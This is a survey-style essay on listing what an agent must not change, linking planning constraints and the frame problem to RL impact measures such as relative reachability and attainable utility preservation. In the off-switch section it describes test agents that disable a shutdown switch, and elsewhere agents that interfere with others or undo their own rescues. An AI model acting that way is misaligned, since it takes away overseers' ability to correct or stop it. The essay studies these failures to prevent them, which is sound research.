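Hands-off goals, don't-disturb constraints and `always` conditions protect only what somebody has written down. A user who asks for more disk space wants the paper kept, but also wants file names, permissions and almost everything else left as they were. Listing all of these recreates the frame problem. A goal mentions a few facts, and a correct plan may change any of the others. The user wants most of those others left alone, so somebody has to say so for each one, and again for each new goal.

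Statements of what must not change closely resemble frame axioms, which McCarthy and Hayes needed to state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. For example, the frame axiom "Archiving `old.log` does not delete `paper.tex`" corresponds to the goal constraint "Freeing disk space should not delete `paper.tex`." Just as *n* actions and *m* fluents can require *mn* frame axioms, *g* goals can require *gm* statements about what to leave alone.

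*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out that frame axioms burden both the person who has to think of them all and the program that has to reason with so many. Listing what must not change in a planning goal creates the same two burdens, and the compilers that Mantenoglou and colleagues tested on hundreds of constraints faced the burden on the program.

An incomplete list does more damage in a goal than in a set of frame axioms, however. When McCarthy and Hayes left out the fact that the caller still has a telephone, their program could not prove that the call would succeed, so they noticed the gap. If a user forgets to protect a file, the planner has more plans to choose from, and the gap may go unnoticed until the file is gone.

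### From ten thousand facts to ten constraints

If a planner records ten properties of each file on a disk, such as whether the file exists, whether it is compressed and whether other users can read it, then a disk with 1,000 files has 10,000 recorded facts. A user who protected these facts one at a time would write 10,000 statements for a single job and 200,000 for twenty kinds of job.

Variables make the list much shorter. One `hands-off` goal containing the variable *f* freezes one property of every file, so ten such goals freeze all 10,000 facts. Dont-disturb needs twenty constraints, two for each property. Either list stays the same length if the disk grows to a million files, so the frame problem seems solved so far.

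But those ten lines also forbid every job that changes a file. A compression job needs an exception for `compressed(f)`, and a clean-up job needs one for `exists(f)`. The author therefore has to decide, for each kind of job and each property, whether the job may change the property:

| How the author writes the list | One kind of job | Twenty kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| One statement per fact | 10,000 | 200,000 |
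| One constraint per property, without exceptions | 10 | 10, but they forbid most of the jobs |
| One decision per property and kind of job | 10 | 200 |

Many of the 200 decisions are easy, but the exceptions often have conditions of their own. A clean-up job may delete files that have a copy on tape, but perhaps not files that belong to somebody else. A tape copy may not be enough either if the operator plans to reuse the tape next week.

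With variables, the length of the list no longer depends on the number of files, but it still grows with the number of jobs times the number of properties. Similarly, in the original frame problem, the list still grows with the number of actions times the number of fluents, even with variables.

### The comparison in print

Several papers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, compare side effects with the frame problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be "many different kinds of 'vase'", including electrical sockets the robot could short out and walls it could damage. Amodei and colleagues add in a footnote, "Intuitively, this seems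 related to the frame problem".

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) write in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that "Side effect avoidance poses a version of the 'frame problem'", because each action can have many effects and explicitly penalizing all the bad ones is impractical. They would like designers to specify only what an agent should do. They also note that writing an exhaustive set of constraints is difficult, just as writing a complete reward function is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the comparison to the frame problem in the same words.

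In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues looked for a way to discourage side effects "without explicitly penalizing every possible disruption". A 2019 revision of the paper also relates the problem to the frame problem.

These comparisons all concern the length of the list. If the problem of listing what must not change is like the frame problem, the remedy for one might also work for the other.

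### Keeping whatever the goal does not mention

The STRIPS assumption was the remedy for frame axioms. The obvious counterpart for goals is a default that the agent leaves unchanged whatever the goal does not mention. Under the strict form of this default, a plan is acceptable only if its final state is the initial state with the goal's facts made true. This treats the whole plan as one STRIPS action whose only effects are the goal's facts.

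The strict default leaves no acceptable plan for `disk-low` in the original file world, where the goal requires a deletion.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a vase and an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but a robot making an omelette has to break the eggs and can walk around the vase. Krakovna and colleagues want to penalize an effect if and only if it is unnecessary for the objective.

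Unnecessary change is hard to define one fact at a time. In the file world, the agent can keep the paper by deleting the log, or keep the log by deleting the paper, so neither deletion is necessary. If the agent could change only the facts that every successful plan changes, it could delete neither file. The default therefore has to compare whole plans and favour those that change less.

Counting the changed facts is the simplest way to do this:

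| Plan | Facts changed, apart from `disk-low` | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `rm(paper.tex)` | `exists(paper.tex)` | 1 |
| `rm(old.log)` | `exists(old.log)` | 1 |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)` | `on-tape(paper.tex)`, `exists(paper.tex)` | 2 |

The ranking is the same as by plan length. The two deletions tie, and the plan that backs up the paper first comes last because making the backup is also a change. Turner and colleagues similarly object that penalties on plain changes of state treat moving a box the same as wedging it irreversibly in a corner.

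This problem does not arise with the STRIPS assumption, which only determines whether a fluent changes. A default for goals must also account for how much each change matters.

Weights would break the tie, but the count also depends on which facts the description of the world includes. Weld and Etzioni mention an action that moves block A from block B to block C. It must delete the fact that A is on B and add the fact that B is clear, even though "clear" just means that nothing is on the block. If the description includes "clear", the move changes four facts: A leaves B, A arrives on C, B becomes clear and C stops being clear. Without "clear", it changes two.

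The distortion can be much larger. If each file's full path is a fluent, renaming a directory of 1,000 files changes 1,000 facts, so it counts as 1,000 times as much disturbance as deleting the only copy of the paper.

Amodei and colleagues make the same point using the example of a spinning fan. Depending on the representation, the fan is either constant or always changing. An agent told to keep the fan as it was might therefore leave it running, or stop the blades to hold them in their original position.

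### Harms that the vocabulary leaves out

A default can protect only the facts that the description of the world includes. Suppose the file world also has an action `truncate(f)`, which empties a file but leaves it on the disk. Emptying either file brings disk use down to 86%. The description has no fluent for a file's contents, so the action's only precondition is `exists(f)` and its only effect is to make `disk-low` true.

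The plan `truncate(paper.tex)` erases the paper's text, yet it satisfies even the strict default, because the final state is exactly the initial state plus `disk-low`. It also satisfies the tape constraint, because `paper.tex` still exists.

Worse, the strict default rules out the sensible alternatives. The agent cannot delete the log, because that changes `exists(old.log)`. It cannot even copy the paper to tape before emptying `paper.tex`, because that changes `on-tape(paper.tex)`. The only plans left are those that empty one or both files.

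A fluent for contents would close this gap, but only if somebody thinks to add it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists six situations in which people may write incomplete goals. The paper is mainly about models learned from data, but most of the situations can also arise with models written by hand. The right-hand column below, which is not from the paper, covers whether a default of keeping everything would help.

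| Situation | Would the default help? |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't realize that a side effect is possible | Yes, if the model includes it |
| The person misunderstands a fluent, such as how small an object has to be to count as `small` | Partly, since the planner protects the fluent as the model defines it |
| The person doesn't know all the fluents in the model | Yes |
| The model has no fluent for the side effect | No |
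| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible | No |
| The person expects the planner to fill the gaps with common sense | Partly, since the default cannot identify changes that the person would accept |

The default helps most when the user forgets to list something, because the planner can protect even a fluent the user has never heard of. It can't make up for an incomplete or inaccurate model.

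### A convention and a claim about people

These failures have a common cause. The STRIPS assumption is a convention for reading action descriptions. If an author forgets that `rm` lowers disk use, the description is wrong, and anyone can find the mistake by running the command and checking the disk. The author can then correct it once for every user and goal.

The default for goals is a claim about what people want, so whether it is true may vary between users and over time. One user may want `old.log` left on the disk, while another would be glad to have it deleted. Running the plan shows what happened to the log, but not whether the user minds.

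The claim has some support as a generalization. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because side effects disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This is plausible for a disk, where people usually put files for a reason, but less so for a directory full of temporary files or a road where another crew has already spilled oil. Amodei and colleagues also note that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

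The default may have one practical advantage over having no default. If it is too strict, the agent finds no plan and the user learns that something is wrong. Without it, the agent may remove something valuable and report success. This advantage is limited, because in the truncation example the agent obeys the default and still destroys the paper.

### Goals with other things equal

The default also has a justification in decision theory. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) asked what a goal reveals about a person's preferences. Having a goal cannot mean preferring every outcome in which it is true to every outcome in which it is false. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but it may get them late, get poor ones, or slip on a peel, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many without.

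Wellman and Doyle instead read a goal as a preference with other things equal. They describe each outcome by whether the goal γ is true and by a *residual b*, which covers everything else that matters to the person. Then γ is a goal if, for every *b*,

(γ, *b*) is at least as good as (¬γ, *b*), whenever both outcomes are possible.

It is a *strict* goal if the first outcome is better for at least one *b*. With several goals, the goals alone rank one outcome at least as high as another only if the residuals are identical and the first outcome satisfies every goal that the second does.

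Under this definition, the user in the disk story who asks for `disk-low` has not claimed that a roomy disk without the paper is better than a crowded disk with it. Those outcomes have different residuals, so the goal does not imply that either is better. A planner that deletes the paper is acting on a preference the user never expressed.

The definition also supports the strict default. If a plan achieves the goal and leaves the residual unchanged, the result must be at least as good as doing nothing, and we need no other information about the user to conclude this.

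Often, however, other things cannot be equal. In the original file world, `disk-low` is true exactly when at least one file is missing from the disk. If the residual includes which files are on the disk, it already determines whether `disk-low` is true. No two possible outcomes then share a residual and differ in `disk-low`, so the definition has nothing to compare. Both `disk-low` and its opposite, a full disk, count as goals only because there is no counterexample to either, and neither is a strict goal.

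One way out is to describe outcomes more coarsely. Perhaps the user cares only about disk use and about whether each document survives somewhere, on disk or on tape:

| Plan | `disk-low` | Paper survives | Log survives | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | yes | yes | – |
| `rm(old.log)` | yes | yes | yes | at least as good |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)` | yes | yes | yes | at least as good |
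| `rm(paper.tex)` | yes | no | yes | the goal does not determine this |

These are the answers the user would want, but they depend on someone having decided that a document's survival matters and its location doesn't. Weld and Etzioni's tape constraint expresses the same decision. "Other things equal" is a good account of what a goal means, but the author still has to decide which other things count.

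Wellman and Doyle use a raincoat example to show that whether something counts as a goal can depend on the attributes used to describe outcomes. A person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear it otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate attributes, wearing the coat is not a goal, because the preference reverses with the second attribute. They then describe the same outcomes with different attributes, including "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". Under this description, putting on the coat indoors also changes another attribute, so other things are not equal. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, where the person prefers to wear the coat, so wearing it becomes a goal.

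The definition also casts doubt on the routine planning step of splitting a goal into parts and pursuing each separately. Wellman and Doyle prove that a combination of conditions can be a goal even if one of them is not, and they warn that subgoals may have undesirable side effects. For example, a user may want a file archived and deleted without wanting deletion alone.

They concluded that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. To compare outcomes with different residuals, a designer has to add information such as how strongly the person prefers one goal to another. They still valued goals as a shortcut, because full utility functions seemed to require a great deal of computation.

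### Wishes and unconstrained variables

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), shows what can happen when somebody tries to write the missing conditions one at a time. The story describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device's owner uses a wheelchair and cannot enter a burning building to rescue his mother, so he sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

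If the owner forbids explosions, the owner's mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes one bad outcome and leaves others. Yudkowsky compares the growing wish to a giant lookup table containing the owner's judgement of every possible course of events. He concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

A default of keeping everything unchanged would protect the life and health of the owner's mother without a special clause. But it would not settle the trade-offs Yudkowsky raises next, because a list of facts to preserve doesn't specify which to give up first. The owner would rather not lose the family dog, but he would accept its death to save his mother. If a beam has crushed her foot, no rescue can leave her unharmed.

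In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description, and not about machines failing to understand or predict those values. On that reading, the story is also an argument about the length of the list of what must not change.

But his conclusion is too strong for most planners. The Outcome Pump can bring about almost anything physics allows, while a classical planner can only combine the actions in its description. The original file world has ten actions, none of which involves a gas main. So how much a safe request must include depends on both what the agent can do and what the user values.

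The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, he warns, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a delivery planner that minimizes travel time will run every van at top speed if its objective leaves out fuel and wear.

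*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions how general this is. A system that maximizes the number of widgets it produces gains from controlling more and more of the world, but a system that only has to produce 15 seems to have much less reason to. The post then argues that chance brings the danger back. If the system's utility is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, its expected utility is

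−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)².

Even with the average at exactly 15, the system can gain by reducing the variance. It might build excess capacity or take control of its suppliers so that nothing disturbs production.

Classical planning excludes this second danger because actions have fully predictable results, so the variance is zero. Russell's warning also applies only weakly to a planner that stops at the first valid plan, since it has no reason to push any variable to an extreme. The warning applies more strongly to a planner that looks for the shortest or otherwise optimal plan, because it will make any unmentioned fact false if that saves a single step. Amodei and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

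### When a short list is enough

A designer might reply that short, general constraints work well enough in practice. The tape constraint, for example, covers every file in one line. Amodei and colleagues observe that very different tasks can have similar side effects, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A designer can therefore write one constraint for many goals, as Weld and Etzioni intended. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well "if we know exactly what the agent must avoid".

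This reply is correct for the original file world. Whoever writes the tape constraint can check the five kinds of action and see that only `rm` can destroy a document's last copy. The check takes no longer with a million files than with two. So a domain can contain many objects and still be narrow, as long as it has few kinds of action and few properties.

A short list may also look complete because hand-written models often omit the harms that would have made it longer. Klassen and colleagues call such models "in harmony" with their goals, which specify exactly what should change in the modelled world.

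The author has to repeat the check whenever the agent gains a new action. The tape constraint covers `erase(f)` but not `truncate(f)`. To protect a file's contents, the author must add a fluent for them and then review every action that might affect it.

Checking every command against every constraint is manageable when the set of commands is fixed. Rodney has forty-odd UNIX commands, so twenty constraints would give at least 800 combinations, which a small team could check in a few days. The list would still cover only the effects that the command descriptions include.

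*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that without a general method for avoiding side effects, developers will have to limit AI systems to narrow domains where the designer can list everything the agent should not do. It also warns that such lists are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps. A designer could write such a list for a disk-cleaning tool with a dozen reviewed commands, but not for a softbot that can install and run new programs, because nobody has reviewed what those programs might change.

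## Impact measures as a replacement for the list

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the problem of unmentioned facts again in the 2010s. Their agents try to maximise total reward rather than reach a goal state. An agent rewarded only for moving a box will therefore knock over a vase if this saves a single step. Amodei and colleagues describe such a reward function as implicitly indifferent to everything it leaves out.

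Amodei and colleagues suggest penalizing change in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of change, so that nobody has to list what to protect. The designer then has to define change. The simplest definition is the distance between the present state and the initial one, but they reject it because the agent would also resist change from other sources, including natural processes and other agents. A disk-cleaning agent, for instance, would have a reason to restore files that their owners had just deleted.

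A better comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues therefore also suggest starting with a policy that is known to be safe but does the job poorly, then improving it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing the agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can convey about future states. It fits this purpose badly. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A penalty on empowerment could even lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

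### A price on change

Most later proposals have the form

total reward = task reward − λ · *d*(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state against which the designer measures change, *d* measures deviation from it, and the weight λ scales the penalty. This split comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the retitled revision of their paper on relative reachability.

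They prefer a penalty to a constraint because a penalty allows trade-offs. In their example of the vase and the omelette, suppose the omelette earns 50 points, walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, and breaking either the vase or the eggs loses 10 points. The robot then breaks the eggs and walks around the vase, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

### Counting the states that remain reachable

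Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent can still do afterwards, rather than counting changed facts. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In the simplest version, in a deterministic world, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if some sequence of actions leads from *x* to *y* and 0 otherwise. A discounted version multiplies this value by a factor slightly below 1 for each step taken to reach *y*.

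An *unreachability* penalty, *d* = 1 − *R*(current; baseline), applies whenever the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

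where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline and the sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

The file world can serve as a worked case. Leave out compression and printing, and add two actions: `erase(f)`, which removes a tape copy, and `recover(f)`, which copies a file from tape back to the disk. Each file is then on the disk, on tape, on both or on neither, which gives 16 states for two files. The agent can reach all 16 from the start. Taking the initial state as the baseline, the penalties after each plan are:

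| Plan | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm(old.log)` | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)` | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| `rm(paper.tex)` | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| `rm(paper.tex)`, `rm(old.log)`, `erase(old.log)` | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

Relative reachability permits, without penalty, the same plans as the 1994 tape constraint, even though nobody has told the agent that the last copy of a document matters. It also penalizes losing both documents more than losing one.

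This success depends on the two added actions. Without `erase` and `recover`, the agent can reach only eight states from the start. Deleting the paper makes six of them unreachable, and so does archiving the paper before deleting it. The measure scores the two plans equally because in that model the agent has no further use for a tape copy, however useful it is to the paper's author. The measure also misses any harm that the model has no fluent for.

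The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of states, or about 262,000 pairs for the 512 states of the original file world. Krakovna and colleagues say it is intractable in anything more complex than the small grids they used, and suggest sampling representative states instead.

### Keeping other goals attainable

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that designers correct a reward function when they see it go wrong. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected function would value. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

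The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. For each of them, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect, from state *s*, if it took action *a* now and then devoted itself entirely to *Rᵢ*. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

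and the agent maximizes *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty / scale, where *R* is its actual task. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the enlarged file world, take γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary functions, one for `old.log` and one for `paper.tex`, each of which gives 1 point for every step its file is on the disk. An agent that leaves a file alone forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points for it. If it deletes `old.log`, it can recover the log from tape and loses only the next step's 0.9 points, which leaves 9.1. If it deletes `paper.tex`, it gets 1 point for the current step and nothing afterwards.

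| Action at the start | *Q* for the paper | *Q* for the log | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| `rm(old.log)` | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| `rm(paper.tex)` | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.45 |

If freeing the disk earns 1 point and λ is 0.67 (Turner and colleagues' default), deleting the log is worth about 0.97 and deleting the paper about 0.70, so the agent deletes the log.

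These two auxiliary functions were chosen to value the files, which may seem like another way of writing the list. Turner and colleagues' most interesting result is that this kind of choice may be unnecessary. They generated their auxiliary functions at random, 30 by default, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go together with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with many different goals that involve a factory floor.

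### Interference and offsetting

The remaining choice is the baseline. If things other than the agent can change the world, a poor baseline gives the agent incentives it would not have without a penalty.

The *starting-state* baseline is the state the agent began in. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish to a hungry person at the end, who eats it. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

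The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline leads to a problem called *offsetting* in another grid, where a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses points for deviating from the baseline at every step the vase is intact. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

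Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to remove this incentive. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's current state. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to run two simulations further into the future, one starting after the agent's action and the other after it has done nothing, and compare them. The agent does nothing during either simulation. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all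 later moments.

A third grid contains a box that the agent has to push aside. The shortest route pushes it irretrievably into a corner, and a slightly longer one doesn't. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interferes | succeeds | succeeds |
| Inaction | succeeds | offsets | succeeds |
| Stepwise inaction | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

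The unreachability penalty failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box either way is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so the penalty doesn't favor the better route. Undiscounted relative reachability passed all three tests, even with the inaction baseline, as long as it penalized only decreases in reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

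These results are modest. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, where 1 is ideal, so those two tests mainly check that the penalty doesn't make things worse. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a measure outside the laboratory could use it as the reward.

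### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five grids, with episodes of at most 20 steps. In *Options*, the agent should not push a crate into a corner. In *Damage*, it should not bump into a person, and in *Interference*, it should not stop a pallet on its way to someone. *Offset* is the example of the vase on the belt. In *Correction*, the agent is about to be switched off and can prevent this by disabling the switch. It should leave the switch alone, even though being switched off keeps it from finishing its task.

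| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
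| AUP without simulated futures | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The *Correction* column shows why AUP penalizes increases in attainable reward as well as decreases. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that does not, so penalizing only decreases gives it no reason to accept shutdown. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing both also hinders desirable change.

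The same column shows why the simulations matter. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a point for every step the agent remains on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, while doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The one-step comparison therefore penalizes the agent 1 point for avoiding shutdown, whereas a comparison with actually being off would penalize it 250.

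The table covers an early version of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and absolute differences, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about which quantity to measure. The agents that planned ahead also had perfect models of their grids. Both teams built their grids to expose particular failures. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have a complete solution, since there may be bad incentives that nobody has tested for.

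### Dont-disturb and restore as penalties

Relative reachability and AUP are both special cases of what Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = Σ *wₓ* · *f*(*Vₓ*(*s*′) − *Vₓ*(*s*)).

Here *x* ranges over some sources of value, *Vₓ*(*s*) is the value of state *s* according to *x*, and *wₓ* is a weight. The function *f* either keeps only the losses or counts all differences.

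The 1994 constraints also fit this formula, although none of the papers makes the translation. For dont-disturb(*C*), let *x* range over the instances *C*θ, and let *Vₓ*(*s*) be 1 if the instance is true in *s* and 0 if it is false. Set every weight to 1 and count only losses. With the initial state *W*₀ as the baseline, *d* is the number of conditions that were true at the start and are false now. A plan satisfies dont-disturb if *d* is zero after every action. Counting gains as well as losses gives a `hands-off` goal.

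| Device | Baseline | What counts as change | When it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | initial state | listed conditions that became false | after every action | overrides the goal |
| restore | initial state | listed conditions that became false | at the end | yields to the goal |
| Relative reachability | any of the three | states the agent can reach less easily | at every step | weight λ |
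| AUP | stepwise inaction | gains and losses in attainable reward | at every step | weight λ |

The difference in force is partly a difference in the size of λ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which maximizing a penalized reward gives the same solution as obeying a constraint. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point. If the penalty for each broken condition is more than 1, doing nothing scores higher than any plan that breaks one, and the agent in effect refuses the order. If the penalties for all the conditions still broken at the end total less than 1, the agent achieves the goal and tidies up as far as it can. Weld and Etzioni's order of priority therefore corresponds to one weight above the value of the goal and another below it.

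The main change since 1994 is that a general quantity replaces the hand-written conditions, as shown in the third column of the table.

Amodei and colleagues rejected the starting-state baseline used in the first two rows. It caused no problems in 1994 because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent was the only cause of change. In such a world, doing nothing leaves everything as it was, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, and there is nobody to interfere with. Krakovna and colleagues likewise say that the starting-state baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change.

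If other people use the disk, the constraint has to change. One option is to compare each state *W*ⱼ with the state *W*′ⱼ that would exist at the same moment if the agent had done nothing:

if *W*′ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

If somebody else deletes `paper.tex`, the file is missing from both states and the agent has done nothing wrong. With the original formula, an agent that could foresee the deletion would have to prevent it. Weld and Etzioni wanted that behaviour only from a "vigilant" agent, and it counts as interference when nobody asked for it.

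Offsetting is impossible in the 1994 scheme for a different reason. A classical goal must be true in the last state, so a plan that achieves the goal and then undoes it fails, whereas an agent rewarded at the moment of success could undo the goal afterwards and keep the reward.

Some undoing is desirable, though, and restore requires it. For example, an agent that uncompresses a file to print it should compress it again. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar case from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no reward for closing it, so the baseline that prevents harmful offsetting also removes the incentive to undo side effects.

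Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that lets an agent undo the steps it took toward completing its task but not the task's consequences. They suggest that a causal graph of the environment, if available, could be used to identify those consequences as whatever is downstream of the goal. They regard offsetting as unsolved, especially for tasks in which the agent earns reward gradually and there is no clear end.

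The resemblance between the two bodies of work doesn't show that one led to the other. Amodei and colleagues cite *The First Law of Robotics* in a survey of related efforts near the end of their paper, where they note that it "focuses mainly on classical planning", but they don't mention it in their discussion of side effects. Krakovna and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Lindner and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues but not Weld and Etzioni.

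### What the designer still has to choose

With an impact measure, the designer doesn't have to write the list, but the weight λ is difficult to set. If λ is too small, the agent causes side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues thought that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good values may be so narrow that a fixed step skips it, taking the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

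In a chaotic environment, there may be no good value. Almost any movement eventually changes the weather somewhere, so the state after an ordinary action differs greatly from the state after doing nothing. The better an agent predicts such consequences, the more of them the measure penalizes. Lindner and colleagues point out that most of these changes don't matter, but causing a hurricane would, so the deviation measure has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

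Their clearest example is a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste. One reaction releases a large amount of oxygen and another a small amount of poison. The controller chooses the poison whatever the value of λ. A general penalty also discourages good surprises, such as a cheap way to capture carbon dioxide. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) makes the same objection to relative reachability, which doesn't account for what people prefer.

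Designers can respond by adding preferences. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting some states more heavily than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and using those tasks as its auxiliary functions. A list of such tasks is much shorter than a list of forbidden changes, since one task can cover every event that affects it. But somebody has to choose the tasks, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the designer may get these values wrong as easily as the original reward.

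Inaction can be a poor baseline too. A car whose controller does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that because the stepwise baseline includes this crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and other tasks would need their own.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP, allows scoring functions other than attainable reward, and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that use past errors to keep a future error rate near a chosen level, to guarantee a long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on adjusting λ by hand, but unlike a dont-disturb constraint, it allows some bad outcomes. One in a hundred jobs may be an acceptable rate if the files at risk are logs, but it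 is much too high if they are dissertations.

### Asking which features may change

Another way to avoid writing the whole list is to let the agent ask for the parts it needs. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with boxes, doors and a carpet in the way. The person who gave the order has not mentioned any of these objects.

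By default, the agent may change only features the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In the method Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent first treats every uncertain feature as locked and looks for a plan that completes its task. If it finds one, it proceeds. If not, it asks the user about a limited number of features and plans again with the answers.

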